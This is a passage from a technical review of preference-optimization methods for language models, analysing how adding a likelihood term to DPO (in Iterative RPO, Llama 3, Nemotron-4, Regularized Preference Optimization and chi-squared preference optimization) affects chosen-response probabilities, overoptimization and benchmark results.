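This is indirect evidence, because the paper didn't measure variety for the run with the term. The higher log-probabilities don't settle the question, since a likelihood term would raise them whether or not variety fell. A better test would cross the two conditions by running one round from the three-epoch model and three rounds from the 100-step model. If underfitting alone explains the results, the term should be useless or harmful to the well-trained model from the first round. If lost variety is the problem, the term should start to hurt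 the undertrained model in later rounds. On the existing evidence, underfitting probably explains the gain and lost variety probably explains the loss. Xiong and colleagues also mention pessimism, the subject of the next section, as a possible reason for weaker scores on the training domain.

### Smaller steps and the model's own samples

In early experiments with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the agent's reasoning collapsed after a few steps of plain DPO. With a rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$, and responses sampled from the model under training, DPO improved the agent without any likelihood term.

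Xiong and colleagues explain this through the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla\pi/\pi$. As the rejected response becomes improbable, $1/\pi$ grows, so they argue that the rejected response dominates the update and training becomes unlearning. Responses the model wrote itself start out fairly probable, and small steps keep them that way.

The imbalance is real, but $1/\pi$ is a misleading explanation for it, because $\nabla\pi$ shrinks as $\pi$ does. For a one-token response, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that token's own score is $1-\pi$, which never exceeds 1. It is 0.99 for a rejected token with probability 0.01, and 0.1 for a chosen token with probability 0.9. The rejected token has about ten times the influence, mostly because the chosen token's probability is already close to 1.

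There is a simpler argument for using the model's own samples. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a given problem. Averaged over its own correct attempts, the gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla p/p$. Averaged over its wrong attempts, it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. At the start of a round the margin is zero, so the average DPO update for that problem is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

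This is a step toward solving the problem more often. A particular correct solution can still lose probability, as long as other correct solutions gain more than it loses. That may be how the agent improved under plain DPO while its chosen responses had lower likelihoods.

If we average the likelihood term the same way and ignore differences in length, it also points along $\nabla p$. With fresh samples, it therefore makes the first step on a problem larger without changing its direction, and the relative increase is greater on problems the model usually fails. This argument weakens as the model moves away from the one that generated the samples, which is a reason to keep the steps small.

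Over several rounds, the agent did better when a third of its attempts came from the previous model than when all were fresh, presumably because of the added variety. Xiong and colleagues changed the learning rate and the sampling together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

Small steps only delay the point at which DPO stops pushing up the likelihood of the chosen response. A likelihood term keeps pushing it up after that point, as *3D-Properties* confirms with a calculation.

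### Llama 3

Meta combined both approaches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The preference data came mostly from the best models of the previous rounds, so the responses were close to what the model being trained would write. Meta used β = 0.1 and added a likelihood term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, ten times the learning rate at which the maths agent collapsed, though the models and training set-ups are too different for a direct comparison.

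Meta says the likelihood term stops the log-probability of chosen responses from falling and preserves the desired formatting. Both responses in a pair also contain the same special tokens, such as the one that ends a turn, so the DPO loss raises and lowers the probability of those tokens at once. Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly, so it left these tokens out of the loss.

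The effect of a weight of 0.2 depends on whether Meta divided the term by response length. Meta cites Pang and colleagues, who did divide, but does not write out the loss. Responses in Llama 3's preference data average 284 tokens. With division, the term starts at about a seventieth of DPO's strength and overtakes it only when the margin reaches about 5. Without division, it starts four times as strong as DPO.

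Meta's account of its DPO training is good evidence that a leading developer thought the term worth keeping. It does not compare runs with and without the term, so it does not show how much the term improved the model.

### Nemotron-4 340B

In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA reports that the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily during DPO while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. Long training also raised scores on one benchmark while lowering them on others. NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the chosen responses to keep the model close to the preference data. This mattered more because the reference model had not generated that data.

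The usefulness of a term that trains the model to reproduce chosen responses depends on the quality of those responses. Where no correct answer was available to check against, NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses, which left 160,000 examples.

The weights are much smaller than Llama 3's, but β was also very small. The next table compares the term's strength with DPO's at a margin of zero. For illustration, the last column uses Llama 3's average length for all three models.

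| | Likelihood weight | β | Relative strength, undivided | The same, divided by 284 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO | 1 | 0.1 | 20 times | 0.07 times |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 times | 0.014 times |
| Nemotron-4, DPO stage | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.007 to 6.7 times | 0.00002 to 0.02 times |

NVIDIA gives the ranges it searched for this stage but not the final values, and doesn't say whether it divided by length. The small β probably contributed to the falling likelihoods, because a margin of 1 requires a gap of roughly 330 to 3,300 nats between the two log-ratios, compared with 10 at β = 0.1. The loss therefore keeps pushing the responses apart for much longer.

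After DPO, NVIDIA ran three rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (a different method from the Regularized Preference Optimization of the next section). It trains the margin to match the difference between the two responses' reward model scores, so it pushes a slightly worse response away only slightly. NVIDIA kept the supervised term but fixed its weight at 0.00001, the bottom of the earlier range. This stage also used a looser quality filter on the chosen responses, which would be a reason to imitate them less.

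Scores changed little in the DPO stage. GSM8K rose from 87.9% to 88.5%, and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.99 to 7.90. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 61.4% to 61.7%, and the first reward-aware round then raised it to 78.2%. Both stages included the likelihood term, so these changes don't isolate its effect.

### Model reports since then

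Published searches over the weight are also rare. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) includes one, which added a supervised loss to DPO with weights from 0.01 to 0.5. A weight of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0. At 0.5, the weighted supervised loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at 0.693, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible for an average per token but far too small for a sum over a whole response, so the code probably divides by length even though the published formula does not.

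Several developers kept the term. Tencent's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) report cites Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 for it and gives the same reason, that it stops chosen responses from becoming less likely. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8B model, trained with DPO+NLL, that grades other models' answers. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the likelihood term and chose 1, but did not try zero.

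The term is also common in models that handle both images and text, through a recipe called Mixed Preference Optimization. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the recipe, which adds together DPO, a classification loss that marks each response as good or bad by itself, and a supervised loss on the chosen response. The supervised loss is meant to make good responses more likely while bad ones become less likely, and so keep the model from collapsing. *InternVL3* (2025), *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describe models trained with this recipe, and *Skywork R1V2* explicitly divides the supervised loss by length. The *RiverONE* (2026) report gives fluency and the prevention of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task well) as reasons to keep the supervised loss.

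*CoRe* (2026), on a system that rewrites queries for video search, directly compares plain DPO with a mixed loss. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses collapsed together under plain DPO but not under the mixed loss. The mixed loss adds two parts to DPO, and one of them, the classification loss, may account for some of the difference.

Others replaced the likelihood term. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) uses DPO-Positive to train a Polish model because DPO can make preferred responses less likely when the two responses differ only slightly. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loss with an optional part that depends on each response's own reward. This part divides each reward by length, applies the logistic function σ, and rewards the difference between the two results.

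That part may not restrain displacement much. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line, so the difference depends almost entirely on the gap between the two rewards. In the 100-token example from the first section, with β = 0.1, its values in states A and B are both 0.0025 and differ by less than one ten-millionth. The two states can give clearly different values only when the rewards per token are much larger.

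It is unclear whether NVIDIA kept the likelihood term in its later work. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two further iterations of reward-aware training for its 49B model, using fresh responses from the current model. The two iterations raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat prompts, from 69.1 to 88.1. The paper lists the learning rate, β, the reward scale and the batch size, but doesn't mention a likelihood term. NVIDIA had added the term to Nemotron-4 to counter falling likelihoods and overfitting, and thought it especially useful because the reference model had not written the preference data. That last reason would be weaker when the responses come from the current model.

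## The likelihood term as pessimism: Regularized Preference Optimization

Most developers who added a likelihood term did so because they saw the chosen responses becoming less likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived the same term in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* while trying to prevent overoptimization, in which training too hard on an imperfect learned reward lowers true quality. They simplified an objective that protects a model against errors in the reward and obtained the DPO loss plus a likelihood term. They call the method Regularized Preference Optimization.

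### One comparison and an unseen response

The motivating example for Regularized Preference Optimization has no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset is a single comparison, in which a judge preferred a to b.

Since a and b start out equally likely, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

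$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This is lowest when π(b) is zero, however much probability a has. A model that always answers a reaches the minimum, and so does one that answers a and c equally often.

| | Reference model | Split between a and c | Always a |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(a) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| π(b) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| π(c) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
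| Average true reward | 0.675 | 0.5 | 1 |

The split model is worse than the model it started from, even though its DPO loss is as low as it can be. Response c has become five times as likely and response a only 1.1 times as likely. The implicit reward for c is therefore about 1.5β higher than the one for a, although no judge compared c with any other response.

Adding −log π(a) to the loss, with any positive weight, breaks the tie. The term is zero for the model that always answers a and 0.693 for the split model.

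The example shows which solutions the DPO loss allows, but training may never reach the bad one. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, each DPO step would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave c's unchanged, so c would lose probability throughout training. Half of the probability can end up on c only if the updates for a and b also raise c's score through shared parameters. Something similar happened in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never", where "Yes" gained probability.

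### An adversary that sets the reward

The judge's comparison is evidence about the difference between a and b, but the reward for c could be anything. A pessimist assumes that it is low. Liu and colleagues express this as a game between the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for choosing responses) and an imaginary adversary that picks the reward function $r$. Write $L(r)$ for the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which is the usual loss for fitting a reward model in RLHF. The objective is

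$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\,\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+L(r)\Big\},$$

where $y$ is a response from the policy, $y'$ is a response from a fixed baseline policy, and η is a positive constant.

The adversary chooses rewards that minimize the total. It can lower the total by giving the policy's responses smaller rewards than the baseline's, but $L(r)$ goes up if those rewards contradict the judges' preferences. Putting b above a therefore raises $L(r)$, whereas lowering the reward for c does not. The constant η sets how large an increase in $L(r)$ a given cut in the policy's value can offset.

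The baseline is needed because preferences give information only about differences between rewards. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without worsening the fit, and the policy's value would drop whatever the policy did.

If the baseline in the three-response example always answers a, and we leave out the KL term, the split policy has a value of $(r(c)-r(a))/2$. The adversary can make this very negative by rating a at the top of the allowed range and c at the bottom, since both ratings are consistent with the judge's preference. The policy that always answers a has a value of zero under every reward function, so copying the baseline is always safe in this game. This is a hint of where the likelihood term comes from.

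### Removing the adversary

Solving the game directly requires finding a new worst-case reward for every candidate policy, which is impractical for a language model. Earlier pessimistic methods were similarly hard to apply because they needed either the worst reward in a region around the best fit or an explicit penalty for uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use algebra to eliminate the adversary.

They begin by swapping the max and the min, so that the adversary commits to a reward first and the policy responds. The swap leaves the answer unchanged only under conditions on the set of reward functions, discussed below. For a fixed reward, the policy's problem is then the RLHF objective from the first section. Its solution is $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r$, and the value at that solution is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Putting this value in place of the inner problem leaves a minimisation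 over the reward alone:

$$\min_r\,\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+L(r)\Big\}.$$

Next comes DPO's own trick of writing the reward in terms of its best policy, $r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel:

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y') = -\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

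The last part doesn't change during training, so it can go. In $L(r)$ the constants cancel as they do in DPO, which turns it into the DPO loss. What remains is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big].$$

If the baseline responses are the chosen ones, this is DPO+NLL with a weight of ηβ. It needs no reward model and no extra computation, because the DPO loss already uses the log-probability of the chosen response.

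The adversary's reward leads the policy to imitate the baseline responses. The quantity $\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')$ measures how much a policy could improve on the baseline response if $r$ were the true reward. The adversary tries to keep this small, so it chooses a reward under which the baseline responses are already close to optimal. The best policy for such a reward gives them high probability.

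If the constant is kept, the added term equals −η times the chosen response's implicit reward. In the first section's example, that reward is 0.5 in state A and −0.5 in state B, so the two losses differ by η. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, which is tiny next to a DPO loss of 0.313. The Iterative RPO loss differs by 0.1 between the same two states.

### The baseline does not have to be good

Liu and colleagues say that the baseline responses could also come from the initial model. The added term would then equal ηβ times the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, by the identity in *From r to Q* described in the first section. This would limit drift from the initial model without specifically favouring the chosen responses.

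The theory requires only that the dataset covers the baseline responses, so rejected responses can also serve as baselines. If b is the baseline in the three-response example, the loss becomes the DPO loss minus ηβ log π(b). At its minimum, c still has no probability, because moving probability from c to a and b without changing their ratio raises π(b) and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The DPO loss favors a over b, and with η = 0.005 and β = 0.1, b ends up about $10^{23}$ times less likely than a.

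In this theory, the likelihood term works by keeping probability on responses that judges have compared. The usual intuition is that it teaches the model to imitate good answers, which is why NVIDIA filtered the chosen responses for quality. Their quality hardly matters when the term's weight is as small as in the example. With the larger weights that most developers use, the term adds a substantial amount of supervised training, and quality probably matters a lot.

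### The guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that solves the game, and π any other policy to compare it with. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of $N$ preference pairs,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left[\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

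The trained policy falls short of π by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, provided the data cover π. All rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota = \sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of meaningfully different possible reward functions. The result holds for $\beta = 1/\sqrt N$ and $\eta=\sqrt{24}\,\iota/\big((1+e^R)^2\sqrt N\big)$.

The coverage coefficient $C$ needs more explanation. Take a candidate reward function $r$ and let $e_r(y,y')$ be the error it makes about the difference in true reward between two responses. Then

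$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

$C$ is large if some reward function is nearly right about the pairs in the dataset but badly wrong about π. In the three-response example with a as the baseline, $C$ is 0 for the policy that always answers a. For a policy that sometimes answers c, $C$ can be infinite, because a reward function can be exactly right about a and b and wrong about c.

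The drawback of pessimism is that the method would avoid c even if c were the best response, and the guarantee would give no assurance of finding it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such caution might explain why the likelihood term lowered their maths agent's scores.

The proof uses two facts. First, the true reward is one of the functions the adversary can choose, so the worst-case value of $\hat\pi$ exceeds its true value by at most an allowance for how well the true reward fits the data. Second, $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of any policy, including π. It remains only to bound how far the worst-case value of π can fall below its true value. That bound doesn't depend on which responses $\hat\pi$ prefers, so the data don't have to cover every response a model might drift towards.

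Let Δ be the (root mean square) error of the adversary's reward on the data, and κ a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function. The adversary gains at most $C\Delta$ from the error. The error also makes the reward fit the preferences worse, which costs $2\kappa^2\Delta^2/\eta$, apart from some sampling noise. The best Δ for the adversary gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C^2\eta}{8\kappa^2}+\frac{3\iota^2}{\eta N}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

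A larger η raises one term and lowers another, and setting η proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ balances them.

This intermediate bound also indicates how much imitation is best, since the η that minimises it is proportional to $1/C$. If the goal is only to match the baseline, $C$ is 0 and η should be as large as possible, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A policy meant to go well beyond the chosen responses needs a small η. $C$ is unknown for real datasets, so the theorem's η does not depend on it.

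A corollary extends the result to new prompts by multiplying the gap by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in training. To argue that this ratio is moderate for two chat benchmarks, Liu and colleagues represented each prompt as a list of 1,536 numbers, projected the lists onto two axes and plotted them alongside the training prompts. They concluded from the plots that the training prompts roughly cover the benchmark prompts. This is weak evidence, because prompts that look close in two dimensions can be far apart in the other 1,534.

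### What the guarantee assumes

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is the most obvious weakness. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(R)$ is the highest probability with which a judge can prefer the best response to the worst. At $R = 3$ this is 95%, a low limit for a dataset that contains some obviously bad answers.

The next table shows how fast the requirements grow. It assumes $C$ = 1 and ι² = 10, which is roughly the value for a choice among a thousand reward functions, and it ignores the KL term. The third column is the theorem's η for 60,000 pairs. The last two columns give the number of pairs at which the bound first drops below $R$. A bound above $R$ is useless, since no gap can be larger than $R$.

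| $R$ | Best beats worst | η at 60,000 pairs | Pairs needed, as stated | Pairs needed, sharper slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.0046 | 2,900 | 390 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0009 | 19,000 | 340 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.00014 | 330,000 | 820 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.000003 | 300 million | 14,000 |

The last column replaces a loose bound in the proof with its exact value. The slope of σ at $z$ is σ(z)(1−σ(z)), and its lowest value between −R and R is $e^R/(1+e^R)^2$. Liu and colleagues bound the two factors separately and get $1/(1+e^R)^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $e^R$. With the exact value, $(1+e^R)^2$ becomes $e^R+2+e^{-R}$, which still grows exponentially in $R$, but much more slowly.

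Some exponential dependence is natural, because when a judge almost always prefers one response, the preferences contain little information about how much better it is. But the figures are optimistic in another way, since a 7-billion-parameter model can express far more than a thousand reward functions.

Swapping the max and min also requires the set of reward functions to be compact and "convex-like", meaning that for any weighted mixture of two functions in the set, the set contains a function that is at least as good for the adversary under every policy. Linear reward models with bounded weights meet this condition, but language models probably don't. Their implicit rewards are log probabilities, so averaging two of them amounts to taking the (rescaled) geometric mean of two language models, and there is no reason to expect another setting of the same network's weights to produce that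 mean. If the swap fails, the likelihood term may still be useful, but minimizing the loss no longer solves the pessimistic game.

The theory also describes the policy that exactly minimises the loss, but a training run stops before reaching it. Razin and colleagues' gradient-flow propositions describe how the policy changes during training, and according to them a likelihood term can be too weak to stop the chosen response's probability from falling.

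Liu and colleagues argue that judges could have preferred either response in most pairs, so the chosen responses are well represented on both sides of the comparisons. The coverage requirement then reduces to the chosen responses covering the target policy, which is reasonable if the target policy's responses resemble them. But most prompts have only one chosen response, so coverage depends on how well judgements about one text carry over to similar texts, which nobody has measured.

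Finally, the theorem's η and β both shrink as the dataset grows, so the weight on the likelihood term is proportional to $1/N$. In practice, developers tune this weight. Swift, an open-source training library, offers it as an optional setting for making training more stable. Liu and colleagues also tuned η and chose 0.005 for both of their datasets, although one has about 60,000 prompts and the other about 7,000. By their formula, η should be about three times larger for the smaller dataset. Their value is close to the table's 0.0046 at $R$ = 1, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because other values of $R$ give an η more than a thousand times smaller.

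This point could help determine why the likelihood term works. If the term mainly supplies pessimism about an uncertain reward, the best weight should shrink as preference pairs accumulate. If it mainly offsets the overlap between the chosen and rejected gradients, the best weight should depend on β and on how similar the responses are, and more pairs of the same kind should make little difference. Training the same model on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 pairs from one source, with the weight tuned each time, would test this with fairly little compute.

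### Experiments on chat models

Liu and colleagues followed the recipes of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, both trained with DPO. For the Mistral series, they started from a 7B Mistral model fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues and trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-judged comparisons, with β = 0.01. For the Gemma series, they started from a fine-tuned Gemma 7B and trained it for two epochs on the smaller dataset with β = 0.05. DPO and Regularized Preference Optimization used the same settings apart from the added term.

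In both series, the chosen responses were notably more likely with the term than without it. Liu and colleagues regard the fall in their likelihood under DPO as a symptom of overoptimization, because a model that overrates poor responses gives them more probability and must give the others less. But any supervised loss on the chosen responses would raise their likelihood, whatever had caused the fall, so this result does not show that overoptimization was the cause.

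The benchmark scores, all graded by GPT-4, are better evidence. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of answers that the judge preferred to those of a GPT-4 model, with and without a correction for length.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: reference model | 5.088 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| Mistral: DPO | 7.278 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
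| Mistral: with likelihood term | 7.381 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Mistral: released Zephyr | 7.200 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Gemma: reference model | 7.266 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemma: DPO | 7.688 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma: with likelihood term | 7.916 | 15.51 | 13.85 |
| Gemma: released Zephyr | 7.719 | 14.78 | 12.14 |

The version with the likelihood term has the highest score in every column. For Mistral, it gained 2.13 points over DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, the sampling error on such a difference is about 2 points, or somewhat less because both models answered the same prompts. Gemma's gain on that benchmark was only 0.15 points, well within the sampling error. On MT-Bench, Gemma gained more (0.23) than Mistral (0.10). If scores on single answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the sampling error on a difference over MT-Bench's 160 questions is about 0.22, so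 neither gain is clearly distinguishable from sampling error.

The gap between the two Mistral models trained with plain DPO is a better guide to the noise. Liu and colleagues' DPO model scored 21.15 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while the released Zephyr model, whose recipe they followed, scored 13.20. That gap is almost four times as large as the one between DPO and the new method, so details of a training run can evidently matter far more than the likelihood term. The comparison also rests on one random seed.

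Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly. For each series they took 200 held-out prompts that they had not used to select η, and kept 150 after removing unusable judgements.

| Models | Prompts | Win rate of the new method over DPO | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 150 held-out | 56.0% | 4.1 points |
| Gemma | 150 held-out | 54.0% | 4.1 points |
| Mistral | 160 from MT-Bench | 57.8% | 4.0 points |
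| Gemma | 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0 | 52.0% | 1.8 points |

If the two models are equally good, the standard error of the win rate over $n$ comparisons is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, or a little lower if the judge declares many ties. On the held-out prompts, 56% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and 54% is about one. Pooling the two gives 55% of 300 comparisons, which is 1.7 standard errors above 50%. Two equally good methods would produce such a result fairly often. A 55% win rate would need about 400 prompts to be two standard errors above 50%.

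All four win rates favour the new method, and the one on MT-Bench is almost two standard errors above 50%. However, they are not four independent tests, because they come from only two pairs of trained models. The likelihood term probably helps a little with chat. The evidence is consistent with a true win rate of around 53% to 55%, but also with no effect.

### Maths, science and coding

A further experiment used the Gemma series with different training code and averaged the likelihood term over the tokens of the chosen response, as in Iterative RPO. The weight was 0.2 and β was 0.5. The models answered without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. ZHLiu627, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that appears to belong to the paper's first author, hosts what looks like the DPO baseline. *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo-avg* describes it as trained with the same method and a supervised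 weight of 0. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of the likelihood term.

| | Reference model | DPO | With likelihood term | Released Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| MBPP | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| MBPP, stricter tests | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 44.7 |

The likelihood term raised scores by 4.6 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on ARC-Easy, both more than two standard errors. The gain was 2.4 points on the stricter version of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, but the benchmark has only a few hundred problems, so this could easily be noise. The term made no difference on the ordinary version of MBPP or on ARC-Challenge.

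The pattern agrees with Pang and colleagues' results. The likelihood term helped most on GSM8K, where plain DPO gained nothing over the reference model, and not at all on ARC-Challenge, where DPO had already gained 4 points. The gain on GSM8K was smaller than in one round of Iterative RPO, 4.6 points against 11.3, and the preference data were general rather than attempts at the benchmark's own kind of problem. The released Zephyr, another DPO model, beat Liu and colleagues' DPO run by 2 points on GSM8K, so part of the 4.6 may come from a baseline run that happened to score low.

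### How strong was the term?

The formula multiplies the likelihood term by ηβ, but Liu and colleagues report η = 0.005 and β separately and describe the implementation only as adding a supervised loss to DPO. The first author (ZHLiu627) also lists the two values separately in a run label, "beta0.01-eta0.001" in *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, and in a repository name, *zephyr-7b-rdpo-full-eta0.005-beta0.1*. Neither name shows whether the code multiplies them.

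The difference is large. The table gives the weight of the likelihood term relative to DPO's push on the chosen response at a margin of zero, and the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios at which the term becomes stronger than that push. The chat experiments presumably summed the term over tokens, because the paper presents averaging as a new variant. The figures for the maths experiment are based on an assumed response length of 200 tokens.

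| Experiment | β | Weight on the term | Relative strength at the start | Gap at which the term overtakes DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, if the code uses ηβ | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 times | 529 nats |
| Mistral, if the code uses η | 0.01 | 0.005 | equal | 0 nats |
| Gemma, if the code uses ηβ | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.01 times | 106 nats |
| Gemma, if the code uses η | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.2 times | 44 nats |
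| Maths, science and coding | 0.5 | 0.2 (averaged) | 0.004 times | 12 nats |

If the code follows the formula, the likelihood term in the Mistral run is a hundredth as strong as DPO at the start and stays weaker until the two log-ratios are 529 nats apart. So weak a term would probably not make the chosen responses notably more likely. The code may instead use η alone, which would better explain the reported curves, though this is a guess. In that case, the experiments used a much stronger term than the derivation prescribes.

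The maths run has the weakest likelihood term at the start, but because its β is large, that term takes over at a gap of 12 nats, compared with 29 in Iterative RPO. Comparing two papers' weights is therefore not enough to tell which method imitates the chosen responses more. Anyone reusing η = 0.005 should first check the code for the factor of β, which changes the weight a hundredfold at β = 0.01.

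## Pessimism without a likelihood term

The likelihood term in Regularized Preference Optimization comes from removing an imaginary adversary from the objective. Other methods aim for similar protection by changing the penalty for leaving the reference model, the reward the model learns from, or the weight given to the judges' labels. Most come with a proof about the true reward, but only the work on SquaredPO tracked how the probability of the chosen responses changed during language model training.

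### A stronger penalty: chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty to prevent overoptimization. Suppose a model moves all its probability onto one response that the reference model writes 5% of the time. The KL divergence is then log 20, or about 3. Their chi-squared penalty grows with the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the model's own responses:

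$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $C^\pi$ is 20, and it takes 20 samples from the reference model, on average, to see that response once. So $C^\pi$ measures how thinly data from the reference model cover the new model's responses.

It also limits how far errors in a learned reward can spread. Let $e(y)$ be the error about the reward difference between $y$ and a response drawn from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

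$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The last factor is the error on the kind of data the judges saw, which more comparisons reduce. The KL divergence gives no such bound, so a model can have a small KL divergence from its reference and still rely on rewards that nobody checked.

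χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward $\beta\log z$ with $\beta(z+\log z)$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where DPO's substitution fails. χPO also clips the margin at twice the largest possible reward.

Unlike DPO, χPO distinguishes the two states from the first section. At β = 0.1 and before clipping, its margin is 15.8 in state A, where the chosen response gained 5 nats, and 1.0 in state B, where it lost 5. But χPO protects the chosen response less as both responses become less likely. Its gradient weights the chosen response in proportion to $1+z_w$ and the rejected one in proportion to $1+z_l$, and both weights start at 2. If the rejected response falls faster, the chosen one gains relative weight, and in the first section's toy pair it would lose only about 0.1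 nats before recovering. Once the ratios $z_w$ and $z_l$ are both close to zero, both weights are close to 1 and χPO behaves like DPO. While the chosen response is below its reference probability, its relative weight stays under 2, so χPO cannot reverse the fall if the two gradients' inner product is more than twice $\|g_w\|^2$.

### What the penalty does to an unseen response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses and two candidate reward functions that differ only on two rare ones. Ten comparisons sampled from the reference model have a 12% chance of including neither rare response. The data then fit both reward functions equally well, and training may select the wrong one. The table shows this case for β = 0.1.

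| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rejected in the data | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Unseen, good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Unseen, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Under DPO, the chosen response loses most of its probability to a response that no judge saw, while under χPO it gains probability. The results differ because χPO's penalty limits the ratio $z$ much more tightly than DPO's KL penalty does. When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under KL can multiply a response's probability by roughly $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 here. Under χPO the limit is roughly $1+R/\beta$, or 11.

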